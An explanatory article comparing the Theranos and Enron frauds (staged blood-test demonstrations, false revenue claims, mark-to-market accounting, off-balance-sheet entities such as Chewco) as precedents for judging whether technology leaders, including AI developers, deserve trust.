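# Theranos and Enron as comparison cases for judging the leaders of technology companies

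## The two companies and the question they are used to answer

Theranos and Enron were American companies that collapsed after their leaders deceived investors. Theranos, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sold blood tests and closed in 2018. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, Texas, went bankrupt in 2001. Both names are now shorthand for corporate fraud, which means deliberately deceiving people, for gain, about something that matters to their decisions. People cite the two companies when they ask whether the leaders of another technology company deserve trust. Lately they have asked this about the developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose systems are hard for outsiders to inspect.

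What we can learn about a different company's leaders from the famous frauds at Theranos and Enron depends partly on what it means to deserve trust. Trustworthiness here means being honest, competent and well disposed enough to deserve reliance, whether or not anyone relies on you. Many people relied on Theranos and Enron. Jickling (2002) recalled in *The Enron Collapse*, a briefing for the US Congress, that only months before its bankruptcy Enron had been regarded as one of the most innovative and best-managed businesses in the country. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, joined the board of Theranos after a two-hour meeting with its founder.

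The fraud convictions at Theranos and Enron are also mainly evidence about honesty, which is only one part of trustworthiness. An executive who never lies to an investor can still misjudge what a product does or care too little about the people it might hurt, so a company unlike either of them could still be a bad one to rely on.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at nineteen, and dropped out of Stanford University to run it. She promised fast, accurate and cheap laboratory tests using a drop or so of blood from a fingertip, instead of the larger sample that an ordinary laboratory takes from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner at the time, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. In the autumn of 2013 the company began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies. It raised more than $700 million from investors, according to *Theranos,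 CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares. Its valuation peaked at $9 billion, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018).

Theranos's decline began in October 2015, when John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was running tests on other makers' machines. Walgreens ended its partnership with Theranos in June 2016, and Theranos dissolved in September 2018.

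Holmes and Theranos settled the SEC's civil charges without admitting or denying them, so those charges remain allegations. In the criminal case, a jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*. That July, another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. Holmes received a sentence of 135 months and Balwani 155. In *USA v. Holmes*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025), for the court of appeals, upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway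 house in August 2027* (2026).

### Enron

Enron was a much larger and older business. It was formed in 1985 by the merger of two gas-pipeline companies, Houston Natural Gas and InterNorth, and Kenneth Lay ran it for most of its history. Jeffrey Skilling, a consultant who joined around 1990, turned it towards trading. Enron bought gas from producers and sold it to large users at prices fixed in advance, and later tried the same with electricity and fibre-optic capacity. Andrew Fastow, whom Skilling had hired, became chief financial officer.

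For 2000, Enron reported revenue of nearly $101 billion and a profit of $979 million, just under one cent per dollar of revenue. It had about 20,600 employees, and *Fortune* named it America's most innovative company six years running. The share price rose from about $30 in early 1998 to a peak of around $90 in the summer of 2000, and was still above $80 in January 2001. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, and the shares became almost worthless. Jickling put the shareholders' losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

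Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004. In May 2006 a Houston jury convicted Skilling and Lay. The Department of Justice's *Former Enron Chief Executive Officer Jeffrey Skilling Sentenced* dates their scheme to between at least 1999 and 2001. Lay died that July, before the appeals were over, and a judge voided Lay's conviction, so listing Lay among the convicted is not quite right. Skilling was first sentenced to 292 months. In 2013 the court cut the sentence to 168 months, after an appeal and an agreement. According to the Department of Justice, Skilling gave up any further challenge as part of that agreement.

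### Investors, boards, auditors and regulators

Several kinds of people had the job, or at least the chance, of catching each fraud, and each kind looks at different things.

An investor gives a company money in exchange for part ownership, or lends it money at interest. A careful investor does due diligence first, which might mean reading the accounts, phoning customers, or hiring an engineer to try the product. Investors have the most bargaining power at this stage because the company doesn't have their money yet. Small shareholders rarely get to do due diligence. Thousands of Enron's were its own workers, who held the stock in their retirement accounts, and a pipeline maintenance worker, for example, had no practical way to investigate the company's trading business.

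Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the managers. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, and it approves the largest transactions. It owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. In practice, directors meet a few times a year and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Their power can be weaker still when the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes. Holmes owned a class of Theranos shares with extra votes, which gave her majority control until she lost it in the SEC settlement. Until then, she could replace directors who tried to dismiss her. In Enron's case, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) put "fiduciary failure" by the directors first among its findings, and also listed high-risk accounting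 and inappropriate conflicts of interest.

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives a signed opinion on whether they present its finances fairly under the accounting rules. The company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. Auditors also check samples and ask questions, so they depend partly on truthful answers. Five of the counts on which the jury convicted Skilling were for false statements to auditors. And because an audit examines accounts, an accounting firm could certify every figure in a blood-testing company's books without knowing whether the blood tests worked.

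Each regulator is a public agency that enforces the law in one field. The SEC oversees what companies tell investors. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal health agency, oversees clinical laboratories, and its inspectors visited Theranos unannounced in late 2015. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees parts of the gas and electricity business that Enron traded in. None of them certifies that a company is honest, and a regulator can examine its own field closely while the deception happens in another regulator's field.

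Enron had all of these watchers, as well as the stock analysts who recommend shares and the agencies that rate a company's debt. By the spring of 2002 people were blaming nearly all of them. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Lieberman, 2002), a statement opening a Senate hearing, named management, the auditor Arthur Andersen, government watchdogs, analysts, rating agencies and finally the board. Two years later, an update of *The Enron Collapse* (Jickling, 2004) described auditors and board members who were unwilling to challenge the managers. If they were unwilling rather than unable, you don't learn much by counting the watchers around a company unless you also know what they had to lose by speaking up.

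### Private and listed companies

Enron was a listed company, so anyone could buy its shares on a stock exchange. US law requires such companies, in return for access to the public's savings, to publish annual reports with audited accounts, publish quarterly reports, and give prompt notice of certain major events, such as the departure of a chief executive or a change of auditor. Companies file these reports with the SEC, and anyone can read them. After Enron's collapse, Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which among other things requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify the accounts personally.

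Theranos was a private company whose shares never traded on an exchange. Private companies don't usually have to publish financial reports, though one with a very large number of shareholders can be required to even without a listing. Investors in a private company see whatever information they negotiate for, and an investor who is afraid of losing a place in a popular funding round may not bargain hard. Everyone else sees what the company chooses to release.

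The two companies' shares were also priced differently. Thousands of people traded Enron's stock every day, and those who thought it too expensive could sell it or bet on a fall. A private company's valuation is usually the price that a few investors agreed to pay for each new share in its latest sale, multiplied by the number of shares in existence. The $9 billion valuation of Theranos was calculated this way. It reflected the buyers' optimism, because people who doubted the company had no market in which to push the price down.

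Private companies are still subject to the law against fraud. When the SEC charged Theranos, Steven Peikin, then co-director of its enforcement division, stressed that being "non-public, development-stage, or the subject of exuberant media attention" does not exempt a company from that law. Private companies have to disclose less to the public than listed companies do, but false statements and misleading half-truths to investors can be fraud at either kind of company.

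Outsiders have reason to worry about listed companies as well as private ones. Enron was a listed company that filed its reports and had its accounts audited, yet its managers used those reports to deceive the people reading them. Published reports give outsiders something useful to check, but somebody still has to check them.

### What people ask of a comparison case

A comparison case is a past event that people use to judge a present one. They use Theranos and Enron this way for three different purposes, often without saying which, and the two cases suit some of these purposes much better than others.

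The most modest use of the two cases is to learn how a deception worked step by step. Visitors to a laboratory may believe they are watching a new machine analyse their blood when another machine, out of sight, is doing the work. A company may move debt into a separate legal entity so that its own accounts look healthier. From a single well-documented case, an investor or a regulator can learn that such a deception is possible and where to look for it, but not how often it happens. Theranos and Enron are well suited to this use because years of litigation and congressional inquiry put so much of the detail on the public record.

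Someone else may want a list of warning signs that should make an outsider suspicious of a company before anyone has proved anything. Such lists usually include secrecy, a celebrated founder and a board full of famous names. Two frauds aren't enough to support a list like this, because a feature is a useful warning only if deceptive companies have it more often than honest ones, and checking that requires looking at honest companies too. Plenty of sound businesses keep secrets and have famous founders. Hindsight can also make a feature look more suspicious than it did at the time. *Fortune*'s six awards now look like a symptom of hype, but in 2000 a reasonable person could have taken them as evidence that Enron was well run.

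The boldest use of the comparison is to conclude that a company's leaders are probably lying because the company resembles Theranos. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding particular investors, on evidence about what she had told them and what she knew, and a resemblance between two companies provides no evidence of that kind about the second one. Liedtke (2022), in *Elizabeth Holmes gets more than 11 years in prison for Theranos scam*, an Associated Press report on the sentencing, described Holmes as a symbol of Silicon Valley's "culture of audacious self-promotion". Treating her as a symbol makes it tempting to extend her conviction to everyone else in that culture, but self-promotion was not the crime. The sample is also biased, because Theranos and Enron are famous for being frauds that people found out. A search for precedents will therefore turn them up far more readily than an equally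 boastful company whose product worked.

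## Theranos and its false claims about a product

Theranos told investors that its own machine could run the full range of laboratory blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, more accurately than a conventional laboratory. Parts of this were plausible, since people with diabetes have long measured their blood sugar from a finger-prick at home. It was harder to run hundreds of different tests this way and get results that a doctor could safely act on.

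### Why a drop of blood is hard to test

A laboratory usually draws several millilitres of blood from a vein. A drop from a finger holds about a twentieth of a millilitre, which is enough to measure an abundant substance such as sugar but may be too little for a scarce one. Suppose a patient's blood carries 20 virus particles per millilitre. A 5-millilitre tube would hold about 100 particles, while a drop would hold one on average. About 37% of drops would hold none, so even a flawless machine would miss the infection more than a third of the time. *Dried Blood Spots for Global Health Diagnostics and Surveillance*, a review of tests on small dried samples, gives the same warning about scarce substances.

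A finger prick can also yield too little blood for several tests. In the study *Universal capillary screening for chronic autoimmune, metabolic and cardiovascular diseases*, participants gave finger-prick blood for a few measurements of sugar and fats and for tests for antibodies linked to autoimmune disease. One prick was enough for 47.1% of them, and almost all the others needed two or more.

A laboratory can increase the volume of a blood sample by diluting it. Mixing one part blood with nine parts of another liquid gives ten times the volume, but reduces the concentration of everything in the blood to a tenth. The laboratory multiplies the reading by ten to recover the patient's real level, which also multiplies the machine's error by ten. If the diluted substance is below the lowest level the machine can measure reliably, multiplying the reading doesn't make it reliable.

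Blood from a finger prick differs slightly from blood drawn from a vein, because the lancet cuts through skin and fluid from the surrounding tissue can mix with the blood. Technicians should therefore wipe away the first drop and avoid squeezing the finger, according to *Improving Anemia Assessment in Clinical and Public Health Settings*. Squeezing can also burst red blood cells, which then spill their contents into the sample. Red cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them, so burst cells can make a healthy person's potassium look dangerously high. Adam Rosendorff, who directed Theranos's clinical laboratory in 2013 and 2014, testified that burst cells were more common in its finger-prick samples than in vein samples and interfered with its devices' readings, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the appeals court's ruling in the criminal case.

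Two drops of blood from the same finger can give different test results. *Drops of Capillary Blood Are Not Appropriate for Hemoglobin Measurement* compared repeated readings of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Repeat readings of vein blood were mostly within 0.5 grams per decilitre of each other, while consecutive single drops differed by up to about 1.2, and occasionally by 2.0. Pooling several drops reduced the difference to 0.6, but it requires taking more blood, which Theranos promised to avoid.

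Finger-prick testing can still work for some tests. *Comparison of Venous and Capillary Differential Leukocyte Counts*, a small study with 36 paired samples, found that white-cell counts from finger and vein blood agreed almost perfectly on a standard analyser. *Home self-testing of complete blood counts in patients with breast cancer* reports that a newer portable blood counter comes close to standard machines when it tests vein blood, though results from finger-prick samples vary somewhat more. The difficulty differs from test to test, so a company has to prove that each one works.

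### What the machines did

In *Startup Ethics*, McGinn (2022) drew heavily on John Carreyrou's book about the company to describe the three parts of Holmes's design. A small capsule, the "nanotainer", held the blood. A technician moved the blood to a plastic cartridge the size of a credit card, and the cartridge went into a "reader" about as big as a desktop computer, which was supposed to run the tests automatically.

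Theranos built several versions of the reader, but only one, the Edison, tested patients' blood. The Edison could do only immunoassays. These tests use antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular substance, to measure how much of that substance is present. A full laboratory also counts blood cells, measures salts and fats through chemical reactions, and copies genetic material to detect it. Holmes wanted a later machine, the miniLab, to do all four kinds of test.

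According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Holmes and Balwani began pursuing contracts with Walgreens and the grocer Safeway in early 2010, when the miniLab was not ready for commercial use. It still wasn't ready as the Walgreens launch of September 2013 approached, so they decided to use the Edison, which could not run most of the tests on the menu. In July 2013 they asked their engineers to modify other manufacturers' analysers, which normally took vein blood, to accept finger-prick samples. The work had to be done in two months. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its own device by the launch date. Validating a test means showing, before any patient relies on it, that it gives accurate and repeatable answers.

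From then on, Theranos tested customers' blood in one of three ways. By the SEC's count, it used the Edison for at most 12 types of test and modified commercial machines for another 50 to 60. For the remaining hundred or more, it used the same kinds of equipment as any other laboratory or sent the samples to an outside laboratory. By July 2015 it had stopped using the Edison. That October, the company said it was using the nanotainer for only one of about 200 tests while it waited for regulators to clear the others, according to IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds* (2016).

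The Edison did badly even on the few tests it was used for. Before testing patients, laboratory staff run a quality-control check by giving the machine a sample whose true value they know and seeing whether the reading comes close. Erika Cheung, who ran these checks, testified that the Edison failed about one in four. McGinn described one occasion when an Edison failed the vitamin D check twice, and a colleague then deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out the result. In an experiment to validate a syphilis test, the Edison detected 65% of the infected samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but Theranos gave the figure as 95% in its validation report.

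### Claims and facts

The evidence about what Holmes told people varies in strength. No court tested the allegations in the SEC's complaint, because Holmes settled. The criminal trials produced sworn testimony and internal documents, which defence lawyers could challenge. Prosecutors and the appeals court have both summarised the trial record, though the prosecutors were arguing one side of the case. A guilty verdict covers a scheme as a whole, so the jury didn't rule on each statement below. On most points, though, the SEC's complaint and the trial evidence agree closely.

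Holmes's broadest claims were about what the machine could do. According to the SEC, she told Walgreens in 2010 that it could perform about 90% of the tests a large central laboratory offers. She and Balwani later told an investor that it could process more than 1,000 of the billing codes that American doctors and insurers use to identify procedures. In January 2014, the investment fund PFM sent Theranos two pages of questions to avoid confusion about the technology, and its witness testified that the answer was "no limitations". At that time, the company's machines were running at most a dozen tests.

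Holmes also told investors that Theranos used only its own analysers. She and Balwani told one investor that a Theranos factory in Newark, California, made them all, according to the SEC. Holmes told *Fortune* the same thing, then sent investors the resulting article. But Theranos ran most of its tests on machines it had bought. This mattered to investors because a company that tests blood on the same equipment as its competitors has no obvious advantage over them. At the end of 2013, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early, and the SEC alleged that it wouldn't have done so if it had known Theranos was using other companies' machines.

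The gap between the revenue forecasts and the actual revenue was enormous. These are the figures from the U.S. Attorney's Office, except for the last entry, which comes from the Ninth Circuit:

| Year | Forecast revenue | Who received the forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $223 million | Safeway, in 2010 | about $500,000 |
| 2012 | $464 million | Safeway, in 2010 | none |
| 2013 | $934 million | Safeway, in 2010 | none |
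| 2014 | $140 million | investors, late in 2014 | about $150,000 |
| 2015 | nearly $1 billion | investors, late in 2014 | $1.9 million in total income reported to the tax authority in 2015 |

Start-ups often make optimistic forecasts, which can be badly wrong without being lies. Theranos's revenue forecast for 2014 is harder to excuse because investors received it when the year was three-quarters over. According to the SEC, projections from that October included $46 million from hospitals and $40 million from drug companies by the end of December, and Theranos had no revenue from either. The SEC put the company's actual revenue at a little over $100,000 and alleged that Theranos gave that figure to a firm it had hired to value its shares.

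Some of the numbers were reports of past revenue, not forecasts. The SEC alleged that in August 2015 Holmes gave a potential investor financial results showing revenue of $108 million for 2014. According to the prosecutors, she told PFM in December 2013 that Theranos had already earned more than $200 million from the military and drug companies. It had earned about $290,000 from the military and $9.6 million from drug companies. The month before, Balwani had told her that the company had about $15 million in cash left and was spending up to $2 million a week.

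Holmes told several investors that the American military was using the device on the battlefield, in Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters. James Mattis, a general who had overseen US operations in the Middle East and later joined the Theranos board, testified that none of this had happened. The military had, however, used Theranos's technology in a study of burns, and the company had shipped a few devices to a base in the United States for evaluation. One device had also flown briefly on a helicopter in Africa, though not on a medical evacuation helicopter.

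Theranos's use of drug-company logos came closest to plain forgery. In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens three reports that praised the device, and described them as independent reports from Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. Theranos had written them. At trial Holmes admitted adding the logos herself, and representatives of the companies testified that they had neither validated the technology nor authorised the use of their logos. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Pfizer considered a Theranos report "not believable". Holmes was still sending such reports to investors in 2014. Daniel Mosley, who invested that October, described the "Pfizer" report as the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability. The false logo misled him because he did what a careful investor should do and gave more weight to an outside expert's opinion than to the seller's.

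Investors also heard that the Walgreens partnership was about to grow. Forecasts they received in late 2014 assumed that Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015, but Walgreens had already cut its target for that year from 500 stores to 200. Theranos had promised to use a needle in the arm for fewer than 10% of customers, but the share never fell below 40%. Unlike most of the facts here, this one was partly visible to the public, because customers knew whether their own blood came from a finger or an arm.

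### How the demonstrations worked

Many investors and business partners asked to see the machine. Theranos showed it to them and took their blood, but arranged the visits so that they could not tell which machine produced their results.

According to the SEC, before the 2013 launch Holmes had employees put Edisons and miniLabs in the room where Walgreens executives would give finger-prick samples. Theranos then ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines elsewhere. Holmes also had rows of miniLabs placed in a room of the clinical laboratory and led the executives through it. The miniLabs were real machines, but they were fit only for research, and Theranos never used them to test patients' blood.

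Theranos also gave demonstrations to investors. Someone pricked the visitor's finger and either put the blood into a Theranos device or took it away "for processing". According to the Ninth Circuit, former employees testified that the device in front of important guests sometimes ran a "null protocol", which analysed nothing, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on another manufacturer's machine.

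Some investors tried to get around the staging by going to a Walgreens store with a doctor's order, as ordinary customers. The SEC alleged that Holmes had employees remove from these orders any test that Theranos couldn't do from a finger-prick, which made the finger-prick service seem to cover everything ordered. One partner at PFM, however, had blood drawn from his arm with a needle at Walgreens. Holmes and Balwani falsely told him that his blood had still been tested on a Theranos device.

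Visitors could not detect this kind of staging by checking that their results were accurate. A visitor whose results matched those from a family doctor might come away impressed, but the match would be evidence about the commercial analyser in the other room that had run the test. To assess the Theranos device, the visitor would have needed to follow the sample from the finger prick to the printed result, or to bring samples with known contents and stay while the device tested them.

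### The 2016 comparison with two laboratories

The first independent study of Theranos's tests appeared in March 2016, after Theranos had raised its money. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Schadt, Dudley and colleagues, 2016) compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, two large laboratory companies that used vein blood. The researchers recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, and looked at 22 common tests, including blood counts, cholesterol, and measures of kidney and liver health.

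Each volunteer gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last draws came from a vein, and the researchers split each into six tubes for Quest and LabCorp. In between, the volunteer had finger-pricks at two Theranos retail sites, which brought the total to 14 samples per person. Because each laboratory tested the same person several times on the same day, Kidd and colleagues could compare variation within a laboratory with variation between laboratories.

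Theranos reported 12.2% of its measurements as outside the normal range, against 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest. On a 22-test panel, that is roughly one extra abnormal result for each healthy person. Schubert (2016) reported in *Power to the People* that Theranos also failed to return a result 2.2% of the time, while the other two laboratories' rates were 0.2% and zero. Theranos's cholesterol readings averaged 9% lower than the others', according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*.

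Some healthy adults have values outside the normal range, and the study had no perfect reference showing who they were, so the 12.2% isn't an error rate. The evidence against Theranos is that its figure was higher than those of two other laboratories testing the same people on the same day, although those two also disagreed with each other on some tests. Joel Dudley, the senior author, said most of the variation was within clinically accepted limits but that several inaccurate results "would have led to incorrect medical decisions", according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers assess accuracy of commercially available lab tests* (2016). Theranos objected that drawing blood from a vein first can distort a later finger-prick sample and inflate the number of rejected samples. That is a fair point about the 2.2%, but it less obviously explains the cholesterol readings.

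The study probably provides very little evidence about the Edison. The researchers collected their samples in July 2015, after Theranos had stopped using it, and most of the 22 tests weren't immunoassays. They were almost certainly measuring how well finger-prick blood worked on adapted commercial machines. Their results show a laboratory service somewhat worse than its competitors, with a particular problem in cholesterol, but nobody could have deduced from them that Theranos was hardly using its famous machine.

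### Voided results and the patients who received them

The strongest evidence against the Edison came from Theranos itself. After federal inspectors found serious problems in its laboratory in late 2015, a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015. His team found a "possible patient impact" for every test the laboratory had reported from the device. Das told Holmes that the machines had apparently never worked properly. For example, the Edison had reported a prostate-related substance in women at levels that only men should have.

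Theranos then voided every patient result from the Edison. According to McGinn, the company voided tens of thousands of results in total. Holmes blamed failures in how the laboratory was run rather than the device itself, and her lawyers argued on appeal that the company had acted out of "an abundance of caution". The Ninth Circuit found that the trial judge had reasonably treated the voiding as an admission that the results had always been unreliable.

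Several people who received wrong results testified. One woman's Theranos result indicated that she was going to miscarry, but her pregnancy was healthy. Another woman tested positive for HIV, but two later tests elsewhere showed that she did not have it. A man's result pointed to late-stage prostate cancer, which he didn't have. Only Balwani's jury convicted on the counts about patients.

Errors can also do harm by falsely reassuring people. Tyler Shultz, an employee who had worked on the syphilis test, worried that a person with syphilis who got a negative result might go untreated and infect others. People who receive a false negative may never find out that it was wrong, so they are less likely to appear as witnesses.

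Rosendorff testified that when doctors questioned strange results, managers pressed him to find explanations other than the test. He resigned in November 2014. His replacement was Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours over the following year, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

It is hard to say how many patients Theranos harmed. Nobody should rely on a voided result, but many of the voided results may have been roughly right by luck. Customers whose blood was tested on unmodified commercial machines may have received ordinary results. In Arizona, 75,217 customers received refunds totaling $4.65 million, about $62 each, but a refund doesn't show that a particular test was wrong.

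### The test that would have settled it

An independent laboratory could have settled Theranos's main claim with a simple experiment. It would have needed a Theranos machine, the Edison, in its own building, and both finger-prick and vein blood from the same few dozen people. It could then have run the finger-prick samples on the Edison and the vein samples on standard equipment, and compared the results. Within days it would have learned that the Edison could do only one kind of test. The 2016 researchers had the right design but no access to the machine, so they could only hand over samples at a shop, like other customers, and wait for the results.

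This experiment wouldn't have required Theranos to reveal how its machine worked. The testers would only have needed to put in blood and read the results, without opening the machine. A company can allow such a test and still keep competitors from copying a new invention, which is an honest reason for secrecy.

Theranos never allowed it. Pfizer's representative recalled evasive answers to technical questions. Holmes cited an evaluation by Johns Hopkins University, but prosecutors said Johns Hopkins had relied on information from Theranos and never validated the device. Holmes also said she had asked the Cleveland Clinic, a well-known research hospital, to compare her technology with ordinary blood draws, but that study had not begun as of late January 2016.

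American law already required something close to this experiment. Three times a year, an accredited agency sends each clinical laboratory samples whose contents only the agency knows, and the laboratory has to test them as it would test a patient's. McGinn reported that Theranos ran some of these samples on both the Edison and commercial machines and got substantially different results, especially for vitamin D. The company sent the agency only the commercial machines' results. Theranos therefore had its own comparison of the machines by early 2014, when Shultz complained to Holmes about the practice. Mosley and other investors had not seen that comparison when they invested that October.

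## Enron and the accounts that hid its losses and debt

The Theranos machine could not do what Holmes said it did. Enron's pipelines and trading desks worked, but its managers deceived investors about how much money the business made and how much it owed. Investors look up these figures in the income statement and the balance sheet, and both of Enron's were wrong for years. The income statement gives the profit or loss for a period, such as a quarter. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given day, and what is left for shareholders, called shareholders' equity.

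People often treat three kinds of wrongdoing at Enron as one. Its managers reported profits that long-term contracts might never earn. They also hid debts and losses in separate legal companies. Its electricity traders manipulated California's power market, a scheme that had little to do with the accounts.

### Profit booked on the day of signing

Most businesses record income as they earn it, so the profit from a 20-year contract appears in the accounts over 20 years. Under mark-to-market accounting, a company immediately records the contract's estimated present value as profit.

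Suppose a company signs a 20-year contract on the last day of the year and expects to earn $10 million a year from it. A dollar due in the future is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest. At 8% a year, the $10 million due in one year is worth $9.3 million today, and the $10 million due in twenty years is worth $2.1 million. All twenty payments together are worth about $98 million. The company reports that $98 million as profit for the year of signing, before the customer has paid anything.

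If the contract really earns $2 million a year, it was worth only about $20 million at signing, and the company overstated its profit by some $78 million. Nobody reading the accounts could tell until the payments fell short. Under this method, the contract also adds only about $8 million of profit in its second year, so a company that wants to report $98 million again has to sign another contract almost as large.

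Enron adopted this method for its gas contracts in the early 1990s, according to the SEC Historical Society. It was legal, and it was compulsory for energy contracts that a company meant to trade. Two senior SEC officials, Herdman and Martin (2001), explained the rules two weeks after the bankruptcy in *Correspondence from Chairman W.J. "Billy" Tauzin and Chairman James C. Greenwood*. A company had to use a quoted market price if there was one. Otherwise it had to make its best estimate, and the rules did not specify how. Traders could generally find energy prices for the next three years, and brokers often quoted them for four or five. Beyond that, estimates of a contract's value could vary widely.

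In the invented contract, about $58 million of the $98 million comes from years six to twenty, for which nobody could look up a price. Mark-to-market accounting works well for a share that trades every day, because today's price is a better guide to its value than the price paid ten years ago. But Clikeman, in *Enron*, notes that many of Enron's contracts had no established market. Even an honest forecast of the price of electricity in fifteen years could be badly wrong, and a dishonest forecaster could pick whatever price gave the profit the company needed.

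### The Blockbuster video deal

Outside its energy business, Enron also reported profits years before it expected to earn them. In April 2000 its broadband division signed a 20-year contract with Blockbuster, the largest American video rental chain, to send films to people's homes over a telecommunications network. The SEC later alleged, in a complaint against two of the division's executives, Kevin Howard and Michael Krautz, that Enron did not yet have the technology to deliver the films and that Blockbuster did not have the rights to distribute new ones online.

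By late summer the division expected to fall short on earnings for the year. Enron estimated the future revenue from the Blockbuster contract, moved the contract into a joint venture, and sold part of its interest in the venture to an investment trust that a Canadian bank, CIBC, had created and funded. The trust paid $111 million. Enron reported $53 million of this as earnings in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. As with mark-to-market accounting, Enron could report almost immediately the profit it hoped to earn over many years.

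Enron and Blockbuster ended the contract on March 9, 2001, before the second of those quarters was over. The contract had produced no revenue for the division, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Enron Broadband Executive Kevin Howard On Conspiracy, Wire Fraud* (2006).

Enron received $111 million in cash, but whether this was a sale or a loan depends on whether the buyers could lose their money. If they were promised repayment, it was a loan, and Enron should have reported it as debt and not as earnings. The SEC alleged that Howard secretly promised nCube, a small technology company in the joint venture, its money back plus a fixed profit. It also alleged that CIBC had an oral guarantee against losing its stake. In an email, a CIBC employee called such deals "'trust me' equity transactions".

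A jury convicted Howard in 2006 and acquitted Krautz. The trial judge threw out Howard's convictions because of a faulty jury instruction, and the appeals court upheld that decision (Fifth Circuit, 2008). In 2009 Howard pleaded guilty to one count of falsifying Enron's books, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Kevin Howard*. His plea is firm evidence that the books were false, but the SEC's fuller account of the secret promises is less well supported because it rests on a complaint and a verdict that was thrown out.

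### Separate companies and the 3% rule

Booking profit in advance brought Enron no cash, and the company was also spending heavily on projects that would take years to pay off. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating. Enron needed that rating for its trading business, because customers who buy gas years ahead want to know that the seller will still be there to deliver it. Selling new shares would have reduced earnings per share. Enron often turned instead to special-purpose entities, which are separate companies set up for one task.

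*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) is the fullest account of Enron's dealings with entities run by its own employees. It presents the conclusions of a three-month internal investigation by a committee of Enron's board, not the findings of a court. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, and Fastow declined to answer most of its questions. Winokur had been a director when the board approved some of the dealings, so Powers and Troubh wrote the parts about the board.

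Special-purpose entities are common and often harmless. A bank might put thousands of credit-card debts into one and sell investors the right to the repayments. Enron financed its Houston headquarters by selling the building to such an entity and leasing it back.

A company normally has to consolidate a business it controls, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. It could leave out a special-purpose entity if an independent outsider controlled the entity and had invested money that stayed at risk throughout. Someone other than the parent company also had to bear the main risks of owning the entity's assets. In practice, the outsider had to invest at least 3% of the value of those assets. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million without any of the debt appearing on the parent's balance sheet, as long as an outsider really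 stood to lose the other $3 million.

The SEC first asked the accounting profession's standard-setters to look at these entities in 1985, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *How Lax Regulation and Inadequate Oversight Contributed to the Enron Collapse* (2002), but the rules were still weak when Enron began to rely on them. The committee's Democratic staff wrote that fact sheet, and they blamed Congress and the regulators as well as Enron.

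### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and California's public pension fund formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron put in $250 million of its own shares, and the fund put in $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debts off its own balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted the pension fund to move to a larger partnership, so it needed a new partner to buy the fund's interest in JEDI for $383 million. Otherwise Enron would have to consolidate JEDI into its own accounts.

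Enron could not find an outside investor, so it helped Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, set up a company called Chewco to buy the interest. To stay off Enron's balance sheet, Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside money at risk, or 3% of the total. Kopper put in $125,000. Barclays Bank supplied the other $11.4 million, using documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it an investment. Powers and colleagues noted that such an arrangement was not unusual at the time.

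However, Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI paid. This deposit protected the bank against losing that amount, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, and Chewco failed the test. JEDI's accounting treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron should have consolidated both from November 1997. That would have added $711 million to Enron's reported debt at year-end.

Enron left a gap of $6.6 million, which is odd because closing it would have legitimately kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off the books. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the cause was carelessness or employees putting their own interests first. When Enron bought Chewco out in 2001, Kopper and a friend ended up with more than $10 million from their joint investment of $125,000.

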